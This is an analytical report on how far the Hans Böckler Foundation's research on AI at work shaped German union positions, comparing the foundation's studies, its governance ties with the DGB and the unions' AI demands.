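# The Hans Böckler Foundation's influence on German union policy on AI

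## The foundation, the unions and the ways research can reach policy

The Hans Böckler Foundation (Hans-Böckler-Stiftung) is the research and scholarship foundation of the German Trade Union Confederation (Deutscher Gewerkschaftsbund, DGB), the umbrella body of eight unions. It runs four institutes from Düsseldorf, funds outside research and supported 2,813 scholarship holders in 2025. For about a decade, it has also studied how digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI) affect work. Over the same period, the DGB and its two largest members, IG Metall (metalworking and related industries) and ver.di (services), set out what they want from employers and lawmakers on AI. The Bundestag, the German parliament, ran a Study Commission on AI from 2018 to 2020, and the federal government adopted an AI strategy.

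Some of the foundation's studies may have influenced the unions' AI policy. But the foundation and the unions share money, leaders and a view of what good work is, so they would probably agree on a great deal even if nobody at the DGB read the studies.

The foundation is named after the DGB's first chair, who wanted workers to be citizens of the economy and no longer its subjects. That idea became law as co-determination (Mitbestimmung), the right of employees' representatives to take part in certain company decisions. According to *Die Stiftung feiert Geburtstag* (2024), an anniversary issue of the foundation's magazine *Mitbestimmung*, the unions set up two bodies in 1954, when co-determination in the coal and steel industries was under attack. One promoted co-determination through publications and training, and the other paid for scholarships. The scholarship body opened a unit for research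 grants only in 1973, and the two bodies merged in 1977.

### Money and control

The foundation had a budget of €101.9 million in the year to September 2025, according to its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2025* (Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, 2026). Nearly two thirds of that, €64.9 million, came from supporters through an arrangement peculiar to Germany. In larger companies there, employees' representatives hold some of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management. These representatives pass part of their fees to the foundation, as do labour directors (the executives in charge of personnel) and managers of union-owned businesses. They pay under a resolution of the DGB's Federal Committee, which consists mostly of delegates from the member unions.

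A further €35.0 million came from the federal education ministry and other outside funders, and the foundation may spend the ministry's share only on scholarships. The research is therefore funded largely by money the foundation receives because of a union decision.

Spending came to €90.0 million, including each unit's share of central costs:

| Unit | What it does | € million, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
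| Scholarships | Supports students, doctoral candidates and, since 2025, apprentices | 43.2 |
| Research funding | Pays for outside projects, more than 150 of them in 2025 | 15.7 |
| I.M.U. (co-determination and corporate governance) | Advises employees' representatives on supervisory boards and in the workplace | 10.7 |
| WSI (economic and social research) | Studies working conditions, collective bargaining and inequality; surveys works councils and the workforce | 9.7 |
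| IMK (macroeconomics) | Publishes forecasts and advice on economic policy | 7.3 |
| HSI (labour and social law) | Studies employment law, including the law of digital work | 3.4 |

The research grants, the I.M.U., the WSI and the HSI matter most for AI at work. The IMK deals mainly with growth, inflation and public budgets.

Under the statutes of the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2023), the DGB appoints all the trustees, of whom there must be at least 29. Scholarship holders nominate two of them, and the academics who look after scholarship holders at universities nominate another two. The trustees appoint and supervise the board, which decides on the foundation's strategy and priority topics, awards the grants and hires the managing director, currently Claudia Bogedan.

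As of December 2025, nine of the board's twelve members are officers of the DGB or one of its unions, and the other three are company executives. IG Metall and ver.di each supply a deputy chair and a head of policy. The DGB's seats belong to its chair and to Thomas Fischer, who runs its department for policy and "Good Work", the unions' term for decent and secure working conditions. People who draft DGB positions on technology at work probably work in that department or closely with it.

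None of this makes the research unreliable. In the mission statement in its annual report, the foundation declares that it takes the side of employees and their families, and it commits its research to the rules of good scientific practice. It also has a scientific advisory board of outside professors. A research body can choose its questions out of sympathy and still answer them honestly. The arrangement does mean that the unions have the most influence at the start, over which questions get funded, and this matters a good deal in working out who influenced whom.

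### The DGB, its unions and works councils

Germany divides lobbying, bargaining and shop-floor representation among three kinds of body, whereas in countries with simpler systems a single union may do all three.

The DGB handles the political work. Its tasks under its statutes, the *Satzung des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes* (2026), include informing parliament, government and EU institutions of the unions' views and putting demands to them. The member unions fund this with 12% of their dues income. Their chairs also sit on the DGB's executive, alongside four full-time officers, so a DGB paper on AI has to be acceptable to eight rather different unions. Such papers tend to set out common positions, which are often general.

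The member unions call strikes and bargain with employers over pay and hours. Together they have 5.4 million members, down from 11.8 million after German reunification. These figures come from *Germany’s trade union apparatus closes ranks with the government* (Schwarz, 2026), an article on the World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the DGB's leadership.

Works councils (Betriebsräte) represent employees in individual workplaces. Employees can elect one in any private workplace with at least five staff, and every employee may vote, union member or not. The council is legally separate from the union and may not call a strike, but it can sign binding agreements with the employer on matters that the Works Constitution Act (Betriebsverfassungsgesetz) assigns to it. In practice, councils and unions rely on each other. Many council members belong to a union, and the unions train and advise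 them.

A union that wants something done about AI can ask lawmakers to give works councils stronger rights, and it can also show works councils how to use the rights they already have. The foundation's research supports both efforts and is meant for unions, works councils, supervisory board members and politicians. The foundation's research newsletter, *Böckler Impuls*, has more than 21,500 subscribers, including many members of parliament, works councillors and journalists.

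### The right that matters most for AI

Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the works council a say over the introduction and use of technical devices that are meant to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Parliament passed it in 1972 with devices such as time clocks and cameras in mind. It has become the unions' main legal means of influencing how software is used at work.

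The statute covers devices "intended" (bestimmt) for monitoring. Since the 1970s, the Federal Labour Court has interpreted this to mean any device objectively capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer's intention. The rule therefore covers most workplace software, which records who did what and when, and any AI system that logs its users' activity.

Under this right, the employer needs the works council's agreement before the system goes live. If they can't agree, either side can call in a conciliation board, which has a neutral chair and an equal number of members from each side. The board's ruling replaces the agreement. An employer who goes ahead without an agreement or a ruling risks a court order to stop.

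It also has limits, as a case from Hamburg shows. An employer there allowed staff to use ChatGPT and issued guidelines for it. Staff used it in a web browser through their private accounts. The works council invoked its co-determination rights, including no. 6, and asked the Hamburg Labour Court to make the employer block the tool. The court refused in January 2024. OpenAI might well be recording what the employees typed, but the employer had no access to those records and so could not use them to monitor anyone. The works council would probably have had a much better case if the company had supplied the accounts and been able to read the usage logs.

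The co-determination right covers surveillance. It doesn't cover whether a system is any good, how many jobs it will eliminate or what the vendor built into it long before the works council heard of it. Works councils and union lawyers had run into these gaps with ordinary software for decades before the foundation funded its first project on AI. That experience is an obvious possible source of the demand in union papers for broader co-determination over AI.

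### One person in two chairs

In 2017 Reiner Hoffmann chaired both the DGB and the foundation's board. *Arbeit transformieren!* (Jürgens, Hoffmann and Schildmann, 2017) lists both posts under his name. The book is the final report of the Work of the Future commission, which the foundation had set up and Hoffmann co-chaired.

One person still holds both posts. Yasmin Fahimi, who succeeded Hoffmann at the DGB in 2022, also heads the foundation's board, according to its list of December 2025. The DGB's congress re-elected her on 11 May 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Yasmin Fahimi re-elected as DGB reinforces fight for democracy and fair working conditions* (2026). The foundation's statutes don't require the DGB's chair to lead its board, but the custom is evidently firm. Elke Hannack, listed in April 2026 as the DGB's deputy chair, chairs the foundation's trustees.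 She also sat on the federal executive of the conservative Christian Democrats (CDU), according to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Jahresbericht 2024*.

The overlap goes well beyond the top posts. Christiane Benner, who leads IG Metall, studied sociology on a scholarship from the foundation, and so did at least two members of the Bundestag who contributed to the anniversary issue, one Social Democrat and one Green. Hoffmann, who was running the DGB by 2014, worked at the foundation from 1984 to 1994 and finished as its head of research funding, according to *Lebenslauf Reiner Hoffmann* (2026), a CV from the German Council for Sustainable Development (Nachhaltigkeitsrat).

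Given these ties, it would be strange if the foundation's work had no influence on the unions. Fahimi and Fischer sit on the board that approves the grants, so they don't need anyone to send them a study on AI. But ideas can also pass from the unions to the foundation. For example, the DGB might decide that AI is a priority, and its officers on the board could then make it a priority topic for research. In a project funded by the foundation, researchers could find that works councils need stronger rights, and the DGB could cite the finding in support of what it already wanted. An outsider would see a study, a matching demand and some people in common, just as they would if the idea had come from the study.

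Research projects funded by the foundation have advisory boards whose members come from universities, unions, associations and politics. A union official on such a board may hear the results a year before they are published, and may also persuade the researchers to take up a new question halfway through. A study's publication date therefore doesn't show when the union learned of the results or whether it influenced the research.

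The foundation's own claims of success are limited evidence of its influence. In its annual reports for both 2024 and 2025, it took the federal government's turn towards more public investment as a sign that an important part of its message had got through. It may have been right, but economists with no link to the unions had pressed for the same thing for years, and the foundation did not trace any decision to a particular study. With AI, the risk of mistaking agreement for influence is at least as great, because so many people were saying similar things at once.

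### Five tests of influence

Five questions help to tell influence from agreement. None is decisive alone, and they are not equally informative.

1. **Does the union paper name the study?** A citation is the best evidence one can hope for, since it proves that the drafters knew the work. It doesn't prove that the work changed their minds. People often settle on a demand first and look for support afterwards. A missing citation proves less than one might think, because position papers are often thinly referenced. The DGB's 2020 concept paper on AI names no study by the foundation.

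2. **Did the study come first?** If the demand was in print before the study was, the published study can't be where it came from. A draft or a conversation still could be. The right order is necessary for most stories of influence and sufficient for none.

3. **Did the same people work on both?** This reveals a route by which an idea could have travelled. At the level of the chair, though, nearly every pair of documents passes, so a pass there is worth little. It is worth much more if the person who drafted the union paper also sat on the advisory board of the research project.

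4. **Is the shared content specific?** That both texts want technology to serve people means nothing, as almost everyone in German politics says so. An unusual proposal, a distinctive way of classifying AI systems or the same odd figure in both texts would be hard to put down to chance.

5. **Is there another plausible source?** For AI there usually is. Works councils had their long experience with section 87(1) no. 6. Ministries, university researchers, European institutions and unions abroad were publishing on the subject too. The more of them had made the same point earlier, the weaker the case for the foundation.

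Each question should also be asked in reverse, because unions can influence researchers too. If a union demand predates a study that repeats its wording, the union probably influenced the researchers.

The answers support claims of different strength. Influence is *documented* when the union paper, or a parliamentary or government record, cites the foundation's work for a particular point. It is *likely* when there is no such citation, but the study came first, the shared content is specific, someone was in a position to pass it on and no other source explains the overlap better. Anything less is *agreement*, which one would expect even without influence because the DGB appoints the foundation's trustees.

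## The foundation's research on AI and digital work

The foundation published most of its main studies on AI at work in or after March 2020, the month of the DGB's concept paper on AI. Among its larger projects, only the Work of the Future commission had clearly reported before the DGB's first AI paper, the discussion paper of January 2019. Much of this research therefore came too late, at least in its published form, to have inspired the DGB's early positions. The studies also support different kinds of conclusions, because they include a panel of experts, a legal opinion and a set of interviews.

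### The Work of the Future commission

In 2015 the commission began studying what work will look like in future and what labour policy should do about it. Hoffmann's co-chair was Kerstin Jürgens, a sociologist at the University of Kassel. The foundation's press release *Wie sich die Arbeit der Zukunft gestalten lässt* (2017) gives the number of experts as 33, while the final report lists 32, including the two chairs. Half were supposed to come from research and half from practice. The practitioners included the heads of the works councils at Volkswagen and Siemens, a government-relations manager from the computer maker HP, deputy leaders of IG Metall and ver.di, and senior officials from the federal labour and education ministries.

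They deliberated for two years, heard outside experts and obtained written opinions. The foundation wanted them to speak as experts, not delegates, and nobody expected full agreement. Jürgens and colleagues therefore marked two kinds of passage in the final report. The commission jointly backed each "Denkanstoß" (prompt for thought), and its members helped to word it. "Debatte" marked questions on which they disagreed or ran out of time. This is more useful than a consensus text because readers can tell which ideas company managers and ministry officials were also willing to support.

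Jürgens and colleagues argued that whether technology helped or harmed employees would depend on what employers, unions and the state did with it, rather than on the technology alone. They thought mass unemployment was less likely than serious disruption and a growing split in the labour market.

Their sharpest warning was that new monitoring techniques and weak data protection would together lead towards the "transparent employee" (gläserner Beschäftigter), which they treated as a matter of human dignity. They also expected difficulties for the legal categories on which German labour relations rest. Online platforms blur the line between employer and employee, and in complex supply chains it is no longer clear where one workplace ends and the next begins. That is a serious problem for co-determination, because employees elect works councils workplace by workplace.

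A commission like this collects little new data. It shows what a group of well-informed people, chosen by the foundation, could agree on in 2017. But it seems to have been a stronger channel for ideas than any of the later studies. Its members included Christiane Benner, who now leads IG Metall; Andrea Kocsis, then deputy chair of ver.di; and Benjamin Mikfeld, who ran the labour ministry's policy department. Thomas Fischer, now the DGB's head of policy, is thanked in the report's acknowledgements. When AI became a political topic in 2018, these people had already spent two years in discussion together. But they also brought their own views to the commission, so it may have recorded union thinking as much as it shaped it.

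### Software that judges employees

In summer 2016, while the commission was still meeting, the foundation held a competition for research ideas on digitalisation. It led to fifteen projects at outside universities and institutes, each described in the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Forschungsverbund* (2019). Two of them dealt directly with AI in personnel management. At Berlin's University of Applied Sciences (HTW), Katharina Simbeck and Jürgen Radel set out to test whether typical algorithms discriminated by sex, age or origin when run on real data, and also to find out whether AI could reduce discrimination.

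AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, led the other project in 2018 and 2019. Its partners were researchers from Braunschweig and Passau and the labour lawyer Peter Wedde. The software the project examined can, for example, sort job applications, analyse an applicant's speech in an interview or recommend employees for training or dismissal, according to Böckler Impuls' *Betriebsräte brauchen mehr Rechte* (2020).

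In *Automatisierung im Personalmanagement*, Wedde (2020) examined automated personnel management systems under labour and data protection law and concluded that works councils need stronger co-determination rights to prevent misuse. According to a press release on the science news service idw, he also wanted lawmakers to stop employers from using unlawfully obtained information in labour court cases.

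The Works Constitution Act obliges employers to give the works council certain information. AlgorithmWatch (2020) argued that an employer hasn't met this existing obligation if nobody can explain to the council how a system works, so a "black box" system falls short of the Act. This argument could be useful to works councils because a duty to explain might cover a system's inner workings, which section 87(1) no. 6 does not cover.

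Spielkamp and Gießler (2020) summed up the project in a working paper, *Automatisiertes Personalmanagement und Mitbestimmung*. They held that it is ethically wrong to turn employees into mere objects of such procedures, but that employees must also learn enough to understand them. The foundation later published an ethical opinion, *People Analytics muss den Menschen zugutekommen*, in which Loi (2021) recommended good data protection, competent users, transparent procedures and careful checks on the effects. It also paid for another AlgorithmWatch study, on how employees can take part when a company introduces AI. In *New study on AI in the workplace* (2023), AlgorithmWatch said the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, would not protect employees enough.

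A legal opinion can show that the law has a gap, but not how many employers use the software or how often it harms anyone. It is also hard to claim that Wedde's opinion influenced the DGB's concept paper. Both date from March 2020, so the DGB's drafters could hardly have worked from the finished text, though they could have heard of the results earlier, for instance through an advisory board.

### Working paper no. 200

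*Künstliche Intelligenz und die Zukunft der digitalen Arbeitsgesellschaft* (AI and the future of the digital working society), by Albrecht and Kellermann (2020), deals with AI at work in general rather than personnel software. Thorben Albrecht was a former state secretary, a top official below the minister, at the federal labour ministry and had served on the International Labour Organization's commission on the future of work. Christian Kellermann taught at HTW Berlin and managed a think tank, Denkwerk Demokratie. The paper lists no party or union post for either man. It gives no month of publication, but Albrecht and Kellermann last checked its web links on 31 October 2020, so it appeared at least seven months after the DGB's concept paper.

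The researchers started from three factors that decide whether a company adopts AI: what the technology can do, what the rules allow and what the company gains. In 2020 they saw a wide gap between the promises made for AI and its actual use. They found neither of the usual forecasts convincing, mass unemployment or higher productivity that creates jobs for everyone. The second depends on savings in one industry creating demand for labour in another, which may not happen if AI replaces work faster than new work appears, or if the gains go mostly to profits and high earners. They expected jobs and incomes to become more polarised instead, with weaker control of the process leading to greater polarisation.

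To judge the effects properly, they wanted continuous public assessment of AI in workplaces as well as in the whole economy. For workplaces they proposed a classification that ignores how a system works technically and looks at its role:

| | A person makes the final decision | The AI makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| **AI as a tool for the work itself** | A1: supports employees | A2: replaces part of their work |
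| **AI for managing staff** | B1: supports managers' decisions about staff | B2: makes decisions about staff |

The first row includes customer chatbots, and the second includes programs that draw up shift plans or select applicants. Albrecht and Kellermann thought A1 needed little regulation and B2 a lot. They were also uneasy about B1, because managers have trouble judging an AI recommendation they can't understand.

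They proposed that lawmakers give employees special data protection for B1 and B2 and ban fully automated dismissals. Because a learning system changes after its introduction, they wanted works council agreements to provide for regular consultation and ways to settle disputes instead of fixed rules. They also suggested that unions help certify whether standard software can monitor behaviour and performance, which might prevent long fights over each new system.

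The paper contains no new data, and it argues for the link between role and regulation without testing it. Its description of machine learning as very far from common sense, written two years before ChatGPT, is now dated. The classification is largely unaffected, since it depends on who decides and not on how capable the system is. The four categories and the idea of union certification are specific enough to recognise if they appear in other texts.

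Albrecht and Kellermann complained that representative data on AI at work were scarce. They named one exception, a research project on IBM's Watson system that IBM and ver.di had commissioned together. So ver.di, at least, had a source of AI research outside the foundation.

### Inside the office

The foundation's most detailed study of actual workplaces came five years later. In *Bots im Büro* (bots in the office), Lühr and Kämpf (2025) studied office work in 21 organisations: seven in IT and communications, eight in services and six in industry. They report 82 interviews from 2017 to 2023 with 35 employees, 26 managers and 21 works council members.

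Four companies (a financial-software firm, a technology group, an electrical manufacturer and a carmaker) account for well over half of the interviews, while eight of the 21 cases have just one each. The researchers were looking for pioneers and found interviewees through company representatives, union officials and works councils, so workplaces where management and works council barely speak are probably under-represented. Most of the interviews also predate ChatGPT. They deal with customer-service chatbots, machine learning and "robotic process automation", software that takes over routine steps on a screen and need not involve AI.

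Lühr and Kämpf found that most companies were still experimenting with AI. Some wanted to cut costs, others to develop new products or cope with a shortage of skilled staff. One bank used AI to recognise documents and extract data so that its scarce specialists could work on harder cases.

The study's main argument is that an AI system works well only if employees use their knowledge to prepare the data, train the system and fit it into daily work. Employees who fear for their jobs have little reason to do this, and an agreement that protects their jobs reduces that fear. The study concludes that co-determination therefore helps the company too, and that employees gain bargaining power because the company needs their cooperation.

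Lühr and Kämpf found that not everyone gains. Clerical staff lost some tasks and took on others, and their standing in the company could fall or rise. Where business stagnated and management cared mostly about costs, jobs could slowly disappear, although the researchers thought co-determination could largely cushion this. One data scientist complained that the collective agreement had clear rules for promoting software developers but none for her own job. She thought the works council did not understand her work. Some of her friends had already left for better pay.

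The mechanism is plausible, but one of the concluding headings makes a stronger claim: "KI funktioniert nicht ohne Mitbestimmung" (AI doesn't work without co-determination).

The study can't support that, because its cases were not selected to compare companies with and without works councils, or even companies with strong and weak ones.

The emphasis shifts between the foundation's own summaries of the project. Böckler Impuls' *Roboter am Schreibtisch* (2024) said AI could bring deskilling and job cuts but also better work. Böckler Impuls' *KI braucht Mitsprache* (2025) led with the need for co-determination, though it still mentioned lost tasks. Busy politicians and works council members are more likely to read these one-page summaries than the study.

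### Negotiating over AI

A researcher at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin studied employee representatives through interviews, with funding from the foundation and the labour ministry. The results appear in HIIG's *Between experimentation spaces and traffic light systems* (2023), which does not give the number of interviews. Representatives often couldn't tell that a system contained AI because the AI was part of a standard software package. Vendors cited trade secrets, management passed on too little information, and the people in charge were sometimes based abroad and had never heard of German co-determination.

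Some representatives coped by agreeing to pilot projects with clear limits and by writing agreements about a system's purpose and effects instead of its technical details. Some companies used a "traffic light" scheme that sorts systems by risk into those that can go ahead without a separate agreement, those that need a special review and those that are not allowed. The study shows that these methods exist, but not how common they are or whether they protect workers.

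In a related paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz und betriebliche Mitbestimmung*, Köhne, von Richthofen and Send (2023) reported on a January 2022 workshop with 26 works council members and union officials, most of them from an IG Metall network on AI and automation. The labour ministry paid for the project, with no money from the foundation. Like Albrecht and Kellermann, participants preferred agreements that set out a process over rigid technical rules. They disagreed about whether they needed a definition of AI or a deep technical understanding of it. IG Metall therefore also got research on AI directly from a ministry-funded project, and its own members supplied much of the content.

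The foundation's practical guidance also both draws on workplace experience and informs it. Ernesto Klengel, who directs the foundation's labour law institute, and the labour lawyer Wolfgang Däubler edited a 2025 handbook, *KI im Betrieb* (AI in the workplace), for people who deal with AI in companies. One contributor, the former justice minister Herta Däubler-Gmelin, based her tips on her experience advising works councils in negotiations over AI agreements, according to the foundation's *Eine Frage der Gestaltung* (2025). A handbook can spread good practice quickly, but it isn't a test of whether the advice works.

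### A larger survey for comparison

Interviews in a few dozen workplaces can't show how widespread anything is. The best comparison for that is a survey by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which is funded by the federal research ministry and the state of Berlin. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack 2026) reports the results, based on telephone interviews with managers at 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. It also draws on interviews with works council members at 224 of these companies in 2024 and 233 in 2025. All the companies had a works council and at least 50 employees, and the sample favoured larger firms and industries likely to use AI, so the figures don't describe German business as a whole.

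| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with AI in regular use | 50% | 62% |
| Companies using or piloting AI in human resources | 18% | 25% |
| Works council members who felt management told them enough about AI | 25% | 37% |
| Works councils that had done nothing to build AI expertise | 70% | 51% |
| Companies with an agreement specifically on AI | 4 | 31 |

In the works council interviews, shown in the last row, the share of companies with an agreement on AI rose from about 2% to 13%. Among the 160 companies that took part in both years, the number rose from 2 to 12, so the increase was not just due to a change in the sample. Most companies still had no such agreement, although a general IT agreement may cover some AI systems.

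The survey supports Lühr and Kämpf on several points. Many companies were still testing AI, and some had dropped it after a pilot. Managers and works councils mostly expected AI to raise skill requirements without affecting the number of jobs, though about a third expected a slight decline in jobs. Among companies that reported productivity gains from AI, 70% used them to reduce overtime and 40% to reduce staff. These findings are consistent with gradual job cuts in some places, though 40% is not a small share.

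The survey gives less support to the idea that AI needs co-determination. About half the works councils reported no real involvement in planning, introducing or overseeing new technology, yet companies still adopted more AI. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that employees accepted AI more readily where works councils took part, but good labour relations may explain both. Since every company in the sample had a works council, the survey can't show what happens without one.

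In 2025, only about 11% of companies used AI for an initial screening of job applications. Among the companies surveyed twice, the use of AI in human resources rose only from 16% to 17%, so the jump in the table may be largely due to the change of sample.

### How independent is the research?

The fifteen-project network gives some support to the objection that a union foundation will pick questions that suit unions. Its stated aim was to find out how to shape digitalisation in line with co-determination and good work, and one project looked for ways employees could build "algorithmic counter-power". No project focused on whether co-determination delays useful technology or costs companies money, and researchers who ask only how co-determination can help will seldom learn when it gets in the way.

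In the foundation's defence, outside researchers did most of the work, and many of them won their funding in an open competition. The foundation also publishes much of the research online for free, under licences that let anyone reuse it, so critics can check the reasoning. Some of the results reflect poorly on co-determination, such as the finding that a works council didn't understand its data scientists.

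But some of the outside researchers have ties to the foundation. Andreas Boes, a sociologist at the Munich institute that carried out *Bots im Büro*, had sat on the Work of the Future commission. Boes, Kämpf and Lühr (2026) have since written another working paper for the foundation. *Bots im Büro* also acknowledges that a foundation employee helped with its final report. These ties suggest a fairly small circle of people who share a starting point, but not that anyone bent the findings. Any bias probably lies more in the choice of questions and in the recommendations than in the observations.

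In the Weizenbaum survey, only 35% of works councils had a say when companies planned new technology, compared with 53% when they introduced it. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack concluded that co-determination should expand at the planning stage, because companies make the key design decisions then. Unions make a very similar demand. Since publicly funded researchers also reached this conclusion, the foundation's recommendations look less partisan, but it is also harder to credit the foundation when the same idea appears in a union paper.

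## What the unions demand on AI and which sources they name

In January 2019, the DGB was already asking for a say in the planning of AI systems. Its discussion paper "Künstliche Intelligenz und die Arbeit von morgen" (AI and the work of tomorrow) proposed the principle of "Gute Arbeit by design" (Good Work by design). Under this principle, negotiation over working conditions starts while developers are still conceiving an AI system. Employees take part from the moment someone defines the system's purpose, and the process includes an assessment of its likely effects.

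The DGB followed with a concept paper in March 2020, *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) für Gute Arbeit*. People often give it the first paper's title, which confuses the dates. The principle dates from 2019, while the six steps for applying it and the ten-point plan for legislation appeared in 2020.

### Six steps, applied to recruitment software

The English version, the DGB's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Good Work* (2020), presents the six steps as sets of questions for employers and employees' representatives to negotiate over. They might do this when a company with a works council wants to buy software that ranks job applicants.

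1. **Goals.** Management, the works council and the recruiters agree on what the ranking is for. Faster hiring and fairer hiring may conflict, so they discuss that first and write the goals down in a form they can check later.
2. **Demands on suppliers.** The vendor provides a "Beipackzettel", the German word for the leaflet in a box of medicine. It explains which criteria the software uses, how good the data are and how someone can check and correct a ranking. The company and the works council then decide how risky the software is, and may rule it out.
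3. **Data use.** They settle which personal data the software may process, who sees the results and how long the company keeps them. If current employees apply for internal posts, the agreement should stop the company from using a low score against them later.
4. **Consequences for work.** They estimate how the recruiters' jobs, skills and workload will change, and how to prevent discrimination. They also consider a complaints board, with the works council deciding who sits on it.
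5. **Human responsibility.** A person makes the final decision. The DGB applied this rule explicitly to personnel selection, to instructions from superiors and to disciplinary steps from warnings to dismissal.
6. **Testing.** The company tries the software out, asks the recruiters and the works council what went wrong, and adjusts it. They keep the right to intervene after the trial.

The fifth step offers less protection than it appears to. If a recruiter with 500 applications reads only the top 20, the recruiter formally makes the final decision, but the software has in effect rejected the other 480. The DGB asked how far AI recommendations bind the people who receive them, but left the answer to each workplace. In this example the second and sixth steps probably matter more, because they let someone find out why the 480 ranked low and do something about it.

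An employer could also decline to take part in much of this. The DGB thought existing law allowed such agreements but gave works councils too little power to insist on them, and the ten-point plan was meant to give them more.

### The ten-point plan

The second point, on co-determination, would have changed the balance of power most. The DGB wanted a "procedural" right, a say over how a company plans, introduces and reviews AI, whatever the system does. It also wanted co-determination over all use of employees' personal data and over in-house training. Finally, it wanted works councils to be able to call in outside experts without first getting the employer's agreement.

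This would go beyond section 87(1) no. 6, because a works council could negotiate about a system that threatens jobs or skills even if the system monitors nobody.

The DGB also called on the state to introduce certification of AI systems under a new law, with independent bodies to test systems and hear complaints, and to fund training for works councils. It wanted a separate Employee Data Protection Act, stronger rules against discrimination by algorithms and a ban on employers using unlawfully obtained employee data in court. It also wanted to make assessments of how AI affects workloads binding, along with an existing duty to assess risks to mental health.

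The last two points were more research on work and data, and ethical guidelines for developers. The guidelines would include a Hippocratic oath, though it is unclear who would enforce it.

### Which sources shaped the concept paper?

The concept paper cites plenty of outside work for different purposes. The DGB mentioned the government's Learning Systems platform (Plattform Lernende Systeme) and an ethics board for personnel software because both broadly agreed with its 2019 principle. It also cited similar ideas in the Bertelsmann Foundation's Algo.rules, a set of rules for designing algorithmic systems. These references show that the DGB was looking for allies, but they don't show where it got the principle.

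Other references are better evidence of influence. The DGB modelled its approach on an assessment list from the European Commission's expert group on AI. For the duties of suppliers, it credited a 2019 declaration by Germany's data protection commissioners.

The DGB also described the "criticality pyramid" that the federal government's Data Ethics Commission had published five months earlier, in October 2019. The pyramid sorts algorithmic systems by how likely and how serious the harm is. The DGB's own steps use "criticality levels" (Kritikalitätsstufen). The word is unusual and the DGB named the commission as its source, so the commission appears to have influenced these steps. The DGB also complained that the commission had ignored the special conditions of the workplace.

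The paper has no comparable reference to the foundation, although some of its demands resemble the foundation's research:

| DGB demand, March 2020 | Closest work by the foundation | Order | How specific is the overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence technology early, before it shapes work | Work of the Future report, 2017 | Foundation first | General |
| Limit the monitoring of employees | Work of the Future report, 2017 | Foundation first | General, and an old union concern |
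| Keep unlawfully obtained data out of court | Wedde's legal opinion, March 2020 | Same month | Specific |
| Certify AI systems | Working paper no. 200, late 2020 | DGB first | Fairly specific |
| Sign flexible agreements and review them regularly | Working paper no. 200, late 2020 | DGB first | Fairly specific |

The Work of the Future report easily meets the tests of timing and shared people, since the DGB's chair co-chaired the commission. The overlap in content is weaker evidence of influence, because unions had dealt with monitoring software for decades and could have concluded without the commission that people can influence how technology is used.

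The commission's more distinctive ideas are mostly missing from the concept paper. The ten-point plan assumes an ordinary workplace and doesn't address platforms or supply chains, which had worried the commission. The paper also doesn't use the commission's phrase "transparent employee". The commission may still have influenced how union leaders thought about AI, but the concept paper's text doesn't show it.

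Wedde's proposal on court evidence is the closest match, and the overlap is specific enough to take seriously. But lawyers for works councils would want such a rule anyway, because a ban on collecting data means little if the employer can still use the data to win a dismissal case. A common source is at least as likely as influence in either direction.

On certification and flexible agreements, any influence would have to run from the DGB to the foundation's researchers, unless the researchers had already shared these ideas with the DGB in a draft or conversation.

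### How ver.di and IG Metall differ

*Künstliche Intelligenz intelligent nutzen für gute Arbeit* (Köster and Seifert, 2026) compares the demands on AI of IG Metall, ver.di and the mining, chemicals and energy union IGBCE. Köster runs an office in Hanover that links universities and unions, and Seifert works for a union-linked education body. The DGB's district for Lower Saxony, Bremen and Saxony-Anhalt co-published the paper as no. 03/2026, with an imprint dated February.

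All three unions want stronger co-determination, transparency, training, data and health protection, and assessments of AI's risks. IG Metall puts more weight on legislation and impact assessment. IGBCE adds quality standards and gender equality. Ver.di adds a human-centred approach, ethical guidelines and collective agreements. Ethical guidelines are voluntary for developers and employers, whereas a collective agreement binds the employers it covers.

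Köster and Seifert explained that union demands have stayed fairly general because the rules must also cover technology that nobody can yet imagine. Such general demands make the foundation's influence harder to trace, because almost any study that favours employees will match a demand for transparency or training.

IG Metall is fairly positive about AI. Its guide for works councils and shop stewards, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, calls AI a basis for skilled jobs and necessary for strengthening Germany as a business location, but also warns of risks. The guide comes from the union's policy department and includes framework agreements. Many of the union's members work in car and machinery factories, so it has reason to worry about their employers falling behind.

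Both unions can draw on research from outside the foundation. IG Metall has its own research foundation, the Otto Brenner Foundation, and the network of works council members that took part in the ministry-funded workshop of 2022. Ver.di has its 2019 innovation survey and an analysis of the DGB's 2022 Good Work Index, a survey of employees, which the firm Input Consulting carried out for the union. Both appear as sources in conference slides published by Gelbe Hand, a union-backed association against racism. The analysis found that 21% of respondents in the service sector worked with AI, as did 41% of those in information and communication.

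In November 2026, ver.di published a joint position paper with the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering (IAO) in Stuttgart, part of a large applied-research organisation. The paper sets out ten principles for work with AI and is meant to combine technical and innovative potential with employees' interests, according to Fraunhofer IAO's *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026). Working with engineers may help ver.di persuade companies that would dismiss a paper from the DGB's own foundation.

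The unions also survey the people they represent. Three such surveys appear in the DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), a special issue on AI of its newsletter *einblick* from February 2026:

| Union | Whom it surveyed | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| IG Metall | Works councils in 2,600 companies | 27% of workplaces use AI; 73% of works councils see easier work, 32% more outside control and monitoring, 20% job cuts and 4% new jobs |
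| ver.di | More than 13,000 people in IT and telecommunications | 49% often or very often feel at the mercy of AI and digital technology; 5% have substantial influence over its introduction |
| IGBCE | About 10,000 employees in its industries | A third report a works agreement on AI |

These surveys give the unions figures about their own industries, often from people who see AI's effects firsthand. They are weaker evidence on jobs, because a works council may blame AI for cuts that management would have made anyway. IG Metall cautioned that its own results don't show whether jobs rise or fall overall.

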